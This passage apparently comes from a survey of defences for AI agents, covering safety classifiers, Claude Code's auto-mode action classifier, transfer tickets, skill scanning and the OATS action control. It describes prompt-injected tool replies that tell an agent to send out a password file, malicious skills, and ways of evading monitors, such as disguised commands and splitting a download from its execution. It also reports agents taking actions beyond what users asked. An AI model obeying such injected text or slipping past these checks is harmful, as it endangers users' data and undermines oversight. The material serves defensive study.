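It works in two steps. While the model writes, a small detector computes a score from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates anyway, so this step costs almost nothing. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation. The final score is

z = 0.55 z_d + 0.45 z_c,

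where z_d comes from the detector and z_c from the classifier. With z_d = 2 and z_c = −3, for example, z is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule the detector's alarm.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless queries refused would be slightly lower. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack obtained answers to all eight.

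Two of the improvements are less certain than they look. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the original study's 0.38%, but in their own table the figure is only 0.073% for the older design and 0.036% for an intermediate version without the detector. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

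The saving in computing is much clearer, since the new system adds 3.5% as much as the older one. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and that Anthropic now estimates about 1%.

These classifiers screen for information about weapons, so they would not flag a weather server that leaks users' locations. Protection against a harmful component depends more on controlling actions.

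### A classifier for an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stop reading them closely. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing the current project. A language model gives every other action a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about those it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent can try a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks a person.

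| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' real work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most false alarms but lets more harm through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so it is imprecise. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode has since become the default on several plans.

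In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents' data and tools, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to using one model to guard another. They argue that if hidden instructions on a web page mislead the agent, they may also mislead a filter model that reads the same page, but they do not test this.

Auto mode partly avoids the problem because its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the tools' replies or the agent's explanations. If a weather server's reply tells the agent to post a password file to a web address, the classifier judges only the posting, which the user never requested. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a tool's reply or invented it. A separate filter reads the tools' replies to warn the agent about suspicious instructions, so the objection still applies to it. The objection could also apply to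 the supervisor model that Yang and colleagues themselves propose, unless its designers keep untrusted text away from it.

### Checking each transfer against the task

Fixed rules avoid this objection because hidden text cannot influence them. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) uses such rules to check everything an agent sends out while using a skill. Before the run, a language model writes a "ticket" that lists what the task requires. The ticket can narrow the operator's permissions but never widen them, so a skill that misleads this model gains no extra access. During the run, ordinary software allows a transfer only if it goes to the right recipient, contains the expected kind of file and stays within the permitted amount.

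For example, a user might ask the agent to email a weather report to a colleague, and a malicious skill might tell it to send the colleague a password file too. A list of approved addresses would let both emails through, but the ticket would block the password file.

In tests with malicious skills, an unauthorised transfer succeeded in 27.5% of runs with no control, 15.8% with a list of approved destinations and none with tickets. The list also blocked 5.7% of harmless runs, while the tickets blocked none.

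The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. Each task specified the recipient, the kind of file and the amount in advance, which everyday requests often do not. Also, the attacks used encryption while the legitimate deliveries did not, and the software stopped some attacks because it could not read their contents.

### Combining registry verdicts with action controls

An honest skill can still tell an agent to do something that the user's employer forbids. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a skill that tells the agent to download a company's installation script and run it immediately. The company is real and the script works as described, so ClawHub's scanners rate the skill clean. A bank might still forbid its agents to run downloaded scripts without a person's approval.

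Taneja and Weber examined 66,192 ClawHub skills. The registry's three scanners and its final judge, ClawScan, had all rated 29,257 of them clean. Of these, 705 told the agent to do something that many organisations forbid an unattended agent to do, which in 658 cases was downloading and running code. Taneja and Weber inferred what organisations forbid from two published security standards and did not survey any.

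Taneja and Weber read a random sample of 100 of the 705 and judged that their detector was right about 92. They found no signs of malicious intent in those 92, so the 705 should not all be counted as missed attacks. One publisher, which repeats the same installation line across its catalogue, accounts for 506 of the 705. The other 199 come from 134 publishers.

An agent may also ignore an instruction. Taneja and Weber asked Claude Sonnet 5 to install 53 such skills, one per publisher. It attempted a forbidden action with 23 of them (43.4%), and their action control, OATS, stopped it every time. They combined the figures to estimate how many of the 705 would lead an agent to attempt a forbidden action:

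705 × 0.92 × 0.434 ≈ 281.

This estimate is for one model with at most four turns per skill. Sampling error in the 43.4% alone gives a range of about 193 to 374. More seriously, the 43.4% weights every publisher equally, but most of the 705 skills come from one publisher. The true number would be far above or far below 281, depending on whether the agent usually ran that publisher's installation line.

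OATS uses fixed rules to sort each command into one of 33 categories, without reading the skill's documentation. In 20 of them, the agent can act alone after a set number of approved runs, ten by default. Taneja and Weber calculate that the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% after ten clean runs. In the other 13 categories, which include running downloaded code, the agent can never act alone, regardless of its record.

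If a registry's scan flags a skill as suspicious, the operator can require approval for everything the agent does with it, however good its record. Taneja and Weber propose this rule but have not tested it. A failed re-check could trigger the same restriction.

Combining a scanner with OATS would catch harm that either misses alone. A scanner can detect that a skill's instructions always send messages to an address its author chose, while OATS checks one command at a time and may classify each message as ordinary. OATS is also fairly easy to evade. In a test with disguised versions of dangerous commands, it detected an average of 52% across eight techniques, and none of the cases where one command downloaded a script and a later one ran it. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells OATS, did not test a competing product.

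### The three approaches side by side

| | Install-time scanning | Behavioural attestation | Output filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The component's files or description | A trusted baseline, and a way to send probes or log behaviour | Access to each output or action, and rules or a classifier |
| When it acts | Before installation, and ideally at each new version | At registration and each re-check | During every use |
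| What it can detect | Known malware, dangerous instructions and undeclared capabilities | Differences from the baseline that the probes or logs reveal | Forbidden text or actions, whatever their cause |
| Typical errors | Flags harmless components that need broad permissions; misses new or well-hidden attacks | Flags harmless updates; misses untested behaviour and harm already in the baseline | Blocks legitimate requests; misses harm that resembles permitted behaviour |
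| Cost | One scan per version, plus staff time for false alarms | From a few cents for one-word answers to 15 hours on 16 GPUs for Moonshot's full tests | About 1% more computing for Anthropic's text classifiers; 68 milliseconds per action for OATS |
| Whom one must trust | The scanner's maker, and the registry to deliver the version it scanned | Whoever recorded the baseline, and the host to treat probes like other requests | Whoever writes the rules and runs the filter |

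A filter that must approve every action can also become a point of failure. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe their company's own control system, which refuses all actions if it cannot reach a decision, so a fault in the system also stops the agents. They also point out that even a perfect action control would keep authorising an agent after someone replaced one of its packages with a malicious version. It would block the forbidden actions that followed but not reveal that the package had changed.

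### Four cases

Monday's scan cannot find the weather server's leak, which happens on Friday. If the company runs the package itself, a re-check can log the new connection, and a control on the package's own traffic can block it. If the supplier hosts the server, all three approaches fail, because the leak happens on the supplier's machine. These conclusions follow from the information available to each method, not from an experiment.

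Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested a learned baseline as a defence against servers whose replies change. It stopped some attacks but also raised false alarms on 7.7% of honest replies. It worked poorly against servers that returned genuine data about the wrong subject, as if the weather server sent Rome's forecast when asked for Paris's. Those attacks succeeded 74.0% of the time with the defence and 90.6% without it. Some of the other successful attacks came from servers that returned nothing, which the defence could detect but not repair. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that a scan before use would miss all these attacks, but they did not run a scanner.

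Scanning is the best first defence against a component that was malicious from the start, because it can reject the component before anyone uses it. Several benchmarks show that scanners detect such components but also raise many false alarms. A re-check will pass, because its baseline is the malicious version itself. An action control can still block the harm if causing it requires a forbidden action, as the tests with tickets showed for skills. None of the three would reveal a hosted server that had been leaking data from its own machine since the first day.

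If a reseller secretly substitutes a cheaper model, the customer has no model file to scan. A text filter might block dangerous answers from the substitute, but it would pass answers that were merely worse. Both points are inferences. Behavioural tests check for substitution directly, and researchers have measured their error rates.

Prompt injection can make an agent use a genuine email tool to harm its user. As Yang and colleagues observe, a manipulated agent can do harm with a tool whose origin and code are valid. Since the tool has not changed, it should pass both a scan and a re-check, though this too is inferred rather than tested. An action control can block the harmful email, and there is some experimental evidence for this. Anthropic's classifier stopped 94.3% of synthetic attempts to leak data, although these were not recorded injection attacks. KNOX's results with simulated tools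 also support this.

### Tests on the same cases

None of these studies tests all three approaches on the same cases. Gao, Liu and He compared scanners with action controls, but did not include a behavioural baseline. On 60 pairs of malicious and harmless skills, Cisco's scanner approved 18.3% of the malicious skills and rejected 20.0% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's SkillSpector approved 1.7% and rejected 53.3%. The action controls were tested only on pairs whose attack involved an outgoing transfer, and only if the agent had attempted the attack in an earlier trial without defences, so their error rates are not directly comparable with the scanners'.

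The MCPShield tests compared several defences on the same malicious tool servers, but they did not include a conventional scan of the servers' files and mostly left out the drift check.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,047 recorded agent sessions, some with tampered tool servers. It compares ten detectors that used the agent's messages and tool descriptions, the operating system's record of its actions, or both. Using both generally worked best, which supports combining different kinds of evidence. But each detector judged a completed session without any record of the component's earlier behaviour. A direct comparison of the three approaches would have to test them on the same components, including harmless updates, malicious updates and components that were malicious from the start.
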